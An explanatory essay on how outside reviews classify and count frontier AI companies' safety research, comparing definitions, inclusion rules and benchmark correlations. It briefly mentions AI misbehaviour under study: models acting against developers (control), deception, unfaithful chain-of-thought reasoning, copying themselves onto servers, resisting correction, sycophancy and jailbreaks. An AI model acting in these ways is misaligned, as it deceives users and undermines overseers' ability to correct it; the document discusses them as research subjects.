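# Deciding what counts as safety research in the publications of frontier AI companies

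## How reviews of company safety publications work

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable and expensive AI models, publish part of their research on making those models safe. Outside researchers have repeatedly conducted portfolio reviews, in which they gather these publications, sort them by subject and compare the totals, usually to find out which kinds of safety work the companies leave undone. Nearly all of these reviews cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some add Meta, Microsoft or others.

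In September 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, released a review called *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew up eleven topics and found no papers on two of them: multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other, and control, which covers techniques that limit the damage a model can do even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

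The finding that three companies published no papers on multi-agent safety and none on control in two and a half years depends on many earlier decisions, and the two zeros have different causes. The zero for multi-agent safety mostly reflects the search. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had a whole team for game theory and multi-agent research and had published work on multi-agent risks, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. Such papers missed the dataset for reasons like a first author who worked elsewhere, no link from DeepMind's website, or a title without any of the search words. The zero for control is mostly due to how new the topic was, since the reviewers knew of only one paper, by anyone, that explicitly framed itself as control work.

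### From search to claimed gap

A portfolio review has six steps, whether or not they are stated: searching for papers, attributing them to a company, deciding which count as safety research, sorting those into categories, counting them, and claiming a gap. Each step uses only the papers left after the previous one, so a paper excluded early is not considered again.

Where reviewers search determines the sampling frame, the set of documents they could find. The IAPS team searched the companies' websites and ran a title search on arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers post papers, often before peer review. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started instead from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications. It held no Anthropic papers, so they added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI.

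Attribution is difficult because many papers have authors at several institutions. Suppose a paper has four authors, the first at a university and the other three at OpenAI. The IAPS rule counts it as OpenAI's only if OpenAI put it on its own website, and otherwise excludes it. Strauss and colleagues use fractional counting, which credits each institution in proportion to its share of the authors, so OpenAI would get 0.75 of the paper. Fractional counting reduces their sample by about two-fifths.

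Reviewers then apply an inclusion rule, the stated test that a paper must pass to count as safety research. The IAPS review required relevance to building systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, while Strauss and colleagues also included reliability and harms that appear after release. The IAPS reviewers read titles and abstracts, and the rest of the paper when in doubt; Strauss and colleagues had help from o3-mini, an OpenAI language model. Dual-use papers are hard to classify because their findings can make a system safer and also more capable or easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

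Once papers pass, reviewers sort them into research areas. IAPS used eleven areas, and Strauss and colleagues used eight. IAPS counted each paper only once, under the area it fitted best, even if it fitted several. An area can therefore seem to have little research because relevant papers were counted elsewhere.

The results of a review also depend on whether it counts papers or citations. Strauss and colleagues count both, across all generative AI research and not only safety. After adjustment for authorship, their five companies produced 1,527 papers and six universities produced 3,578, but the companies' papers drew more citations, 119,845 against 78,858. Neither count measures how useful a paper is for safety. Zach Stein-Perlman, the creator of the tracking site AILabWatch, compiled a list of the safety research that frontier companies published in 2023 and 2024, and he planned to have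 safety researchers score each item. He shelved the plan, largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers.

To claim that an area is neglected, a reviewer needs a low paper count, an idea of how much work there ought to be, and an estimate of how much stays unpublished. A low count alone shows only an apparent gap, meaning that the area looks neglected in the counts whether or not people are doing little work on it. IAPS tried to go beyond the counts by asking whether each kind of research would bring each company a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, or a more useful product. From this, the team named three areas likely to progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, "safety by design" (new kinds of AI system with stronger built-in guarantees), and "model organisms of misalignment" (simple models that researchers deliberately build to show a bad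 trait, so that they can study it). The team left out control, which had no papers, because it saw no particular reason why companies would avoid it if outsiders showed that it worked. It included safety by design and model organisms even though each had at least one paper. The conclusion about neglect therefore relied on the incentives analysis at least as much as on the counts.

### The techniques behind the categories

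Five kinds of work need some explanation, since several of the disputes over counting turn on what they are for.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful, because the trained model responds to what the user is asking for instead of just continuing the text. The method is limited because raters cannot reliably judge work they don't understand. Researchers working on scalable oversight are looking for ways around this, such as having one AI system check another against written principles or having two systems argue in front of a human judge.

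Robustness means behaving acceptably on unusual inputs, or on inputs designed to cause failure. A driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons may not stop at a stop sign of another shape. A chatbot that refuses to discuss bioweapons may discuss them if a user words the request cleverly enough. One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them.

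Safety evaluations test a model before or after release. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether the model can do something that would enable large-scale harm, such as helping to design a biological weapon or copying itself onto a new server. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model tends to use its abilities for harm, for example to pursue a goal its users never gave it. Companies use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or to train further.

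Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. Developers can inspect every number that makes up a trained model, but they learn almost nothing from the numbers alone. In one experiment that Delaney and colleagues describe, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found patterns inside a medium-sized language model that corresponded to concepts such as deception and unsafe code, then changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening some of these patterns. Researchers hope to detect a deceptive model by looking inside it. Templeton and colleagues claimed only to have shown that this might plausibly become useful.

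Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A human can read it to check whether the answer follows, but this check is much less useful if the text is a coherent account with little connection to how the model reached its answer. Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. One method for improving it splits a question into smaller ones and has separate copies of the model answer them, which makes it harder for any one copy to give a coherent but false account. IAPS classified this work as "honest AI", together with lie detection.

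### The main reviews

Two other projects have different purposes from the IAPS and Strauss reviews. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its newest report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), covers nine companies and 37 indicators, one of which concerns published technical safety research. The annual shallow review of technical AI safety covers the whole field, including companies. Its compilers call it shallow, and they spend about two hours on each entry. They intend it for people who want to look up what is happening in an area or get started in one, so they give no grades and let a piece of work appear under several headings.

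| Review | Companies | Period | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues (IAPS) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 papers | Help funders see what companies already cover |
| Strauss and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; also six US universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 papers, 383 of them in the company group | Compare company and university research; argue for access to data on AI in use |
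| Stein-Perlman's list | Frontier AI companies | 2023 to 2024 | A spreadsheet of papers and other research outputs | Make companies' work on extreme risks visible and encourage more of it |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 Index | Nine, from the US, China and Europe | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 | 37 indicators, one on published safety research | Grade companies |
| Annual shallow review, third edition | The whole field, with separate entries for companies | November 2024 to November 2025 | About 800 links | Orient researchers |

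The totals in the table are hard to compare. Strauss and colleagues included 1,178 papers, about fifteen times the IAPS total, but 795 of them came from the university group. The other 383, from companies, are still nearly five times the IAPS total. Strauss and colleagues also covered two more companies and twice the time span, and used a broader definition of safety, all of which would raise their count.

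The reviews are also not independent of each other. Strauss and colleagues took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from the IAPS dataset, and Stein-Perlman based his list partly on it, with a narrower focus on extreme risks. If two of these reviews find little work in an area, their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent searches would give, because a paper that IAPS missed was more likely to be missed again. Both later projects also added sources of their own, so they depend on IAPS only in part.

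Two papers from 2026 take similar steps across the wider field. *Whose Safety?* samples 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 to compare safety research with ethics research and to see how often abstracts mention harm to people or engage with race. The sample can include company papers accepted by those conferences, but not reports published only on a company's website. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* adds papers to its AI safety set from a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta alongside nonprofits and academic groups. It uses affiliation to help find safety research, whereas IAPS used it to decide whose research a paper was.

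### Who uses the results

IAPS wrote with funders in mind. A foundation or government that knows what companies are doing can avoid duplicating their work, and it may prefer to fund approaches the companies aren't pursuing. But Delaney and colleagues warn against treating their table as a list of what to fund, because it leaves out how promising an approach is, whether it might do harm, and who is well placed to pursue it. For example, companies published very little on safety by design, but the British government's research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into one branch of it. Evaluations were among the categories with more publications, but the team still thought outsiders should fund them, since a company has reason to write tests that its own models will pass.

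Organizations that rate AI companies also use these reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition of the index, drew on the IAPS mapping to assess companies' strategies for existential safety, although the mapping covered only three of the six companies assessed. The 2026 edition relies on AILabWatch's tracking of safety research, and the institute's staff added newer work and companies that the tracker leaves out. The indicator covers research relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability, scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluations.

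It is hard to tell how much such a record affects a company's grade. Published research is one of four indicators in the "existential safety" domain, and reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit to give the domain a single grade. With equal weights, research would make up a quarter of one domain out of six, or about 4% of the overall grade. A long list of papers evidently doesn't guarantee a good grade, since the highest grade in that domain in 2026 was a D+, which both Anthropic and OpenAI received. Some reviewers doubted the value of popular research areas, objecting to interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring on the grounds that "detection is not prevention".

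Strauss and colleagues, writing for policymakers, found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or errors that expose a business to lawsuits. They argue that outside researchers therefore need structured access to records of how AI systems behave in use, with legal protection for the companies that provide it. The figure for universities was only 6%, so commercial motives are a less complete explanation than the 4% alone would suggest, though Strauss and colleagues can answer that academics lack the data to do better. Their argument concerns a gap in post-deployment research, meaning research on a model's use and effects after release. IAPS excluded work on reducing the risks of already deployed systems from its count, so its 80 papers could not have revealed that gap.

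## Which harms and which stages of a model's life count

Delaney and colleagues left out the correction and monitoring of deployed systems because their subject was "safe AI development", which means building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. Because they considered only large-scale risks, they also left out most work on stereotypes, hate speech and leaks of personal data, although they note in a footnote that many researchers test models for these things. They also set aside technical governance, such as methods that make a dangerous model harder to steal, and systemic safety, which concerns the world around the AI system (for instance, using AI to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks). They list all this work as research that might also be needed to reduce the risks of AI.

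Strauss and colleagues use a much broader definition. They count both policy and technical papers, covering every stage of a model's life. A paper qualifies if it identifies or reduces any harm from AI, however small, or makes a model even slightly more reliable. Their eight categories include ethics and bias, privacy and security, and the social effects of products on the market, such as addictiveness. They also list performance benchmarking, which isn't necessarily related to harm, in their testing category.

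Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, in *Whose Safety?*, sort every paper into one of four classes according to its main focus:

- Ethics covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody answers.
- Safety covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, including help with weapons of mass destruction.
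- Reliability and explanation covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.
- General machine learning takes everything else.

A language model sorts papers into four classes from their titles and abstracts, using definitions that Silva and Oduro wrote and call their main design decision. None of the classes is officially about a stage of a model's life, but Silva and Oduro introduce stage by adding that ethics research usually concerns systems "deployed or deployable today".

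Silva and Oduro object to the narrow meaning of safety, but they use it to define their safety class because it determines which risks frontier companies act on. These companies publish frameworks that set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, and the frameworks mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### What *Whose Safety?* found

Silva and Oduro drew their 69,290 papers from seven conferences on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics. A first pass kept 8,374 papers that might concern safety or ethics, and a more detailed second pass dropped those that addressed either topic only in passing. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

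The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, when there were 160. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and in 2025 there were slightly more safety papers than ethics papers.

Although the definition of safety mentions catastrophe, few of the papers are directly about it. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the class. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. This must be partly because Silva and Oduro left out preprints and industry reports.

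Safety papers also use different evidence from ethics papers. About 94% of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only 1% of safety papers include studies of people, compared with 11% of ethics papers.

Silva and Oduro counted these papers to find out how AI research treats harm to Black people. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought takes one kind of person, white and bourgeois, to stand for human beings in general. If safety researchers do the same, papers should describe harm to Black people as bias and hardly ever as a safety problem. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Among 254 papers in either class that focus on race, 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms.

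The broadest of their results is that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics papers.

### How much of that contrast comes from the definitions

A paper belongs in the ethics class if it is about harm that AI causes to people or groups. The language model then records whether the abstract mentions such harm, which is nearly the same test. The 78% therefore mostly confirms that the ethics papers are in the right class.

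The same flag puts safety papers at a disadvantage. Silva and Oduro told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone or generic "harmful content". An abstract that warns a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic might therefore be coded as mentioning no social harm, even though a pandemic kills people. In their coding, 37% of safety abstracts frame no harm at all, so a flag that accepted every kind of harm could have marked as many as 63% of safety papers.

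The share of safety papers that mention harm to people also depends on which papers count as safety research. General interpretability research counts even when it uses only toy models, and just 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people. Without the 761 interpretability papers, the share rises from 11% to about 16%.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their results could be circular, because their rules classify most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They offer three checks that are meant to be independent of this classification: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary researchers use for racial harm, and where race-focused papers appear. All three concern race, so none tests the contrast between 11% and 78%. The first check also does depend on the classification, because a paper about racial bias in a chatbot would normally be classified as ethics.

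The results on vocabulary and venue are more robust. For each race-focused paper, whatever its class, the model could record safety vocabulary, ethics vocabulary or both, and it recorded safety vocabulary in only 3. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. A definition of safety is unlikely to have produced that concentration.

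Comparisons within the safety class are also still valid, because the same definition and flag applied to every paper in it. Researchers mention harm to people in 22% of red-teaming papers and 17% of papers on alignment training, but in only 5% of those on scalable oversight. The overall share rose only slightly as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25, though the early figure rests on only 17 papers. I would put more weight on these differences than on the contrast with ethics.

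### The border with ethics and the border with reliability

When definitions differ, more papers move between safety and reliability than between safety and ethics, although arguments about scope usually concern ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, using a definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels, but put only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety in that category. Another 31% went to reliability, 32% to general machine learning and 10% to ethics. Merging reliability into safety, as Silva and Oduro suggest to readers who prefer a broader definition, would raise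 the match from 27% to 58%.

Roytburg and Miller used their labels to study who works with whom, and found that 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. Some of that separation comes from their method, which labels authors by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller concede that a different taxonomy could give different numbers.

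Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, treat reliability as a central part of safety. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from eleven influential works. Their search ended on 1 November 2023. They kept 383 of 2,783 candidates, covering every stage from design to decommissioning, and sorted them by eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail on corrupted images or learn from wrongly labelled data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains the few papers directly about existential risk, along with work on agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction.

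Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety research covers far more than preventing human extinction, and that it continues the safety engineering of fields such as aviation. Their search favoured this result, because looking for "robust" next to "machine learning" finds a lot of work on noisy data. They did discard papers that gave no safety reason for the research, but they also left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, a limitation they acknowledge.

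### Four examples

The table applies the definitions to four kinds of research, with unlearning split in two. Delaney and colleagues stated their decisions on unlearning. The other entries follow from the wording of the definitions, and a reviewer could reasonably decide some of them differently.

| Research | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | *Whose Safety?* | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
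|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning personal data | Out | In | Ethics | In |
| Unlearning weapons knowledge | In | In | Safety | In |
| Bias in hiring | Out | In | Ethics | In only if the findings apply beyond hiring |
| Content classifier | Unclear | In | Safety | Probably in |
| Persuasion by deployed chatbots | Out | In | Probably ethics | In only if the researchers present it as a safety problem |

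Unlearning means removing specific information from a trained model. Interest in it began with privacy law, because EU rules let people ask companies to erase their data, and companies would rather not retrain an entire model for each request. Researchers have since tried it on dangerous knowledge. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2024) located a model's internal representations of hazardous concepts and disrupted them. The model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity fell almost to chance, with little loss on other tests.

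Delaney and colleagues count this kind of unlearning, but they excluded a company paper on removing personal data (Hayes and colleagues, 2024), which they considered valuable but probably less relevant to large-scale risks. They counted only two papers on unlearning, so including this one would have enlarged the category by half, and they cite it only as an example of such work. The split is also a little awkward in a review of technical research, because a method for erasing one kind of information may well work on the other.

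A study of bias in hiring might give a language model identical CVs under different names and compare its recommendations. Strauss and colleagues would include such a study, and they cite hiring as one reason to study bias. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for inclusiveness and also name bias among the concerns of safety research, but their review excluded papers whose contribution is specific to one application. It could therefore leave out a study that applied only to hiring.

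Content classifiers are harder to categorize. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that reads users' prompts and a chatbot's replies and flags the unsafe ones. Delaney and colleagues did not cover Meta, but they would have had trouble deciding whether to count a similar classifier from OpenAI as safety research. It protects a system in use, and much of what it blocks, such as hate speech, is not a large-scale risk in their sense. But a developer can build it before release and use it to block help with weapons. Delaney and colleagues also mention, under robustness, chatbots that decline to answer in unusual situations.

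Strauss and colleagues clearly want work on moderation and filtering included, and complain that only four papers in their database deal with it. Silva and Oduro count guardrails as safety, but they classify as ethics several papers that find toxicity and hate-speech classifiers harm speakers of African American English. Their rules therefore separate research on building a filter from research on whom it wrongly silences.

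Under Delaney and colleagues' definition, whether research on persuasion counts as safety research depends on whether it studies a model before or after release. A pre-release test of whether a model can manipulate people fits the dangerous-capability evaluations they count. A study of how a released chatbot changes its users' opinions falls outside their definition, even though it comes closer to observing actual harm. Strauss and colleagues name persuasiveness in their category for post-deployment risks, but the language model they used put several papers on persuasiveness and flattery under alignment instead, where a reader looking for research on post-deployment risks could miss them.

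### The case for a narrow scope and the case for a broad one

A narrow scope is more useful for answering a specific question. For example, a funder worried about catastrophe learns little from a total that includes classifiers for corrupted images. Broad totals would also make companies look more careful about severe risks than they are, because ordinary improvements in reliability would count. Silva and Oduro objected to the narrow definition but kept reliability separate to prevent this.

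Roytburg and Miller also report what they call the scoping argument, that ethics researchers often call for things like justice or inclusivity, which engineers cannot easily turn into changes to a model. This may be a fair criticism of some recommendations, but it is no reason to leave out a study that measures how often a model rejects qualified applicants of one race, because such a study is as concrete as any test of a chatbot's refusals.

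The weak point of the narrow scope is the word "large-scale", for which Delaney and colleagues give no threshold. A pandemic harms many people in one event, but a biased screening tool used by thousands of employers could also harm many, one at a time. Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, and argue that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely. Their counts show that researchers rarely treat racial harm as a safety matter, but cannot establish what the line depends on, because Silva and Oduro did not measure severity.

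If reviewers of companies take their definition of safety from the companies' own frameworks, they cannot discover what those frameworks leave out. The frameworks also do not fully agree. NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale, while Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

Strauss and colleagues argue for a broad scope because a model's behaviour depends on the product around it. Companies that build on someone else's model may not get the guardrails of the original chatbot, and researchers have published little on how many add their own. Laboratory tests of the model would miss this. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that if safety means preventing extinction, researchers with other motives may feel excluded, the public may misunderstand the field, and people who doubt the extinction risk may resist safety measures. Another argument, which Roytburg and Miller call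 the distraction argument, is that unlikely disasters draw money and attention away from harms already happening, especially to marginalised groups.

Someone could accept all of this and still count narrowly. The worries about participation concern what the word "safety" suggests to outsiders, and reviewers can avoid most of the trouble by giving their subject a more specific name. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they do not want to diminish work on existential risk. Testing the argument about distraction requires separate totals for the two kinds of research. The conference figures from Silva and Oduro give that argument only limited support. Ethics roughly kept its share of all papers while safety multiplied, although the ethics share at the machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%.

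The objection about deployment is harder to answer, because a different name would not make up for leaving out the stage at which people use the system. A broad collection is also safer to build. Anyone can narrow it later if the reviewers have labelled each paper by harm and by stage, whereas widening a narrow collection means searching again. Silva and Oduro partly allow for a broader count, since readers can add the reliability papers to the safety total. But they recorded harms only for papers in the safety and ethics classes, so nobody can yet recalculate the 11% under the broader definition.

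## Judging dual-use work by subject, motive or effect

Reviewers who agree on which harms matter can still disagree about dual-use work. For example, if a company trains its chatbot to stop inventing facts, users come to less harm and the company gets a better product. One reviewer might count the paper because it deals with false statements. Another might leave it out because the company would have done the work for its customers anyway, and a third might first ask whether the training did anything besides raise general accuracy. They are applying different tests:

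- **Subject test:** a paper counts if it is about a harm from AI or a way to prevent one.
- **Motive test:** a paper counts if concern about safety is the reason it exists.
- **Effect test:** a paper counts if the work improves safety more than it improves general capability.

The reviews of company research described so far mostly use the subject test, since their reviewers or language models classify a paper by what it is about. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh moved a little towards motive by discarding papers that gave no safety reason for the research.

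### Subject and motive

The subject test is quick to apply, because a title and abstract usually suffice, but it lets in any capability paper whose authors describe it in safety terms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would sharpen the test by distinguishing mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, from alignment research, which has to demonstrate what nobody can make the system do. On this view, a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1% of cases that a model fails than from its score of 99.9%. The distinction works well for a paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). As a complete inclusion rule, however, it would leave out dangerous-capability evaluations, which show what a system can do and which both IAPS and the Future of Life Institute count as safety research.

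The most explicit motive test comes from *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a language-model benchmark of eleven classification tasks that people would otherwise give to research assistants. In one, the model must decide whether a paper is safety research for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The data for this task come from a bibliography that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published in 2020.

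Under the labelling rule, concern about transformative AI (TAI) must directly motivate the paper. A labeller excludes a paper that "would likely have been written even in the absence of TAI-safety concerns". The paper need not mention transformative AI, because some researchers avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. The stated reason for asking about motive is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Many papers on adversarial examples are relevant to safety, but their authors mostly had capabilities or near-term problems in mind, and a bibliography that included every relevant paper would fill up with such work.

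The RAFT rule also tests a paper's subject. A paper needs substantive content on safety as well as the right motive, and it must be written for researchers and meet a low standard of quality. The rule generally excludes papers on driverless cars and includes papers on the foundations of decision theory for very advanced AI.

A motive test can be much more permissive than this. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They include harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and they don't ask whether the work would have happened anyway. If a company builds a defence against jailbreaks because its business customers demand one, the project passes their test because it aims to reduce harm. It fails RAFT's because customer demand would have been reason enough to build it.

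RAFT acknowledges that judging motivation is "inherently subjective", and in a company it is also unclear whose motivation matters. A researcher may want to prevent a catastrophe while the manager who approves the project wants a more reliable product. The rule's counterfactual wording helps somewhat, since a reviewer can ask whether the paper would exist if either person had been indifferent to safety, but outsiders rarely have the evidence to answer. If they rely on the introduction instead, a company can get credit for safety research by describing its motives in the right way. The rule's stated purpose was to support researchers motivated by the safety of transformative AI and help them find each other's work. Motive is a sensible criterion for that purpose, and an occasional wrong guess does little damage, but wrong guesses matter more when the rule is used to compare companies.

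People often judge research by who produced it instead of by its subject, motive or effect. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) observe that people tend to label research as safety research by default if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, which they call "safety by association". A reviewer who collects everything on a company's safety page likewise adopts the company's own labels.

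### The effect test

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wanted safety researchers to look at effects because well-meant safety work can speed up the development of dangerous systems. A more intelligent model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They therefore consider the effect of greater general capability on safety to be mixed, and call an increase in general capability a "capabilities externality" when it is a side effect of safety research.

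Suppose researchers produce two new versions of a model. The first has a better safety score and the same general capability, so it is plausibly safer. The second improves on both, so the safety score alone is not enough to tell whether it is safer overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest measuring how much a method improves its safety metric and whether it can also be used to raise general capability. For the second measurement, they suggest checking familiar correlates of capability, such as accuracy at recognising objects in photographs.

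Their examples show how often safety and capability improve together. Training on a large general dataset makes models both more accurate and more robust. Teaching a model to satisfy users' preferences makes it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Accuracy, one part of truthfulness, is itself a capability. They advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on honesty or on calibration, which means making a model's confidence match how often it is right.

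Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but they give no formula, and points on a jailbreak test can't be converted into points on a mathematics test. They recommend a stricter version to more cautious researchers, under which work should produce almost no gain in general capability. This mostly avoids the problem of units, but it excludes a method that greatly improves safety and slightly improves everything else.

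They also answer the objection that some long-term safety problems can only be studied on more capable systems. They reply that safety researchers can leave building those systems to the rest of the field and work on the many neglected problems in the meantime. This reply suits university groups better than frontier companies, which make up a large part of the rest of the field.

### How *Safetywashing* measures the overlap

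Ren and colleagues used a three-step method to measure which safety benchmarks a company could improve on just by training a larger model. Their concern was that a company could present this ordinary progress as progress on safety.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominated because of its units.
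2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the twelve results that varies most from model to model. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ the weights, its capability score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. It ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for one of Mistral's largest.
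3. For each safety benchmark, they turned the scores so that higher meant safer and computed the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares rankings. It is 100% if the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable the second safest, and so on, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed.

Ren and colleagues repeated the last step with the amount of computation used in training, for the 21 chat models where they could obtain or estimate it, and got mostly similar results. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

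| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Ethical behaviour | MACHIAVELLI (power-seeking and harm in text games) | −49.9% |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −66.8% |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
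| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Calibration (against accuracy) | Brier score | 95.5% |
| | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness to tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Human-written | −31.4% |
| | Written by another model | −42.8% |
| | Found by automated search over suffixes | −28.4% |
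| Lack of weapons knowledge | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A benchmark's broad research area is a poor guide to whether it does. More capable models know more about ethics, but they also flatter their users more. Within robustness, older tests of altered text track capability but jailbreak tests don't, so a reviewer who removed all robustness papers as disguised capability work would be wrong about much of the area.

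Companies sometimes report the wrong score as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind did this with the part of the BBQ bias test whose questions have answers stated in the text. The test's designers included these questions as a reading-comprehension contrast to the ambiguous ones, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

### What the correlations leave out

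Ren and colleagues compare benchmarks across models, but a reviewer has to classify papers, and many safety papers keep the model fixed and change something else. Ren and colleagues' calibration results show why this matters. The Brier score penalises a model both for misjudging its confidence and for being uncertain. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the penalty for uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better score. The Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy when it is used to compare models, though, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, it may measure calibration quite well when it is used to compare two calibration techniques on one model.

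The same objection applies to Ren and colleagues' verdict on scalable oversight. GPQA consists of hard science questions, so more capable models do better on it. A researcher might use those questions to test whether a non-expert judge reaches the right answer more often after hearing two models argue. The 77.7% figure doesn't measure whether the argument helped the judge. Ren and colleagues reply in effect that norms about holding the model fixed are weak, and that people drop them once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but a reviewer can still check whether a particular paper kept the model fixed.

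A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety either, since random scores would also have one. A strongly negative correlation can be just as misleading. The weapons benchmark tests for hazardous knowledge and gives higher scores to models that have less of it, so a model that knows little about anything looks safe. It is useful for checking whether researchers have removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model, but much less useful for ranking models by how carefully their developers made them safe.

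Rankings also don't show how far apart models score. According to one diagram in *Safetywashing*, a benchmark is open to abuse if it has both a high correlation and a high "slope". The user nostalgebraist, commenting on the post that accompanied the paper, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that the paper's methods section never explains the term. If it means the slope of a fitted line, the second condition matters in practice, because models may line up neatly by capability on a test where the best and worst are two points apart. A developer would gain little on such a test by scaling up.

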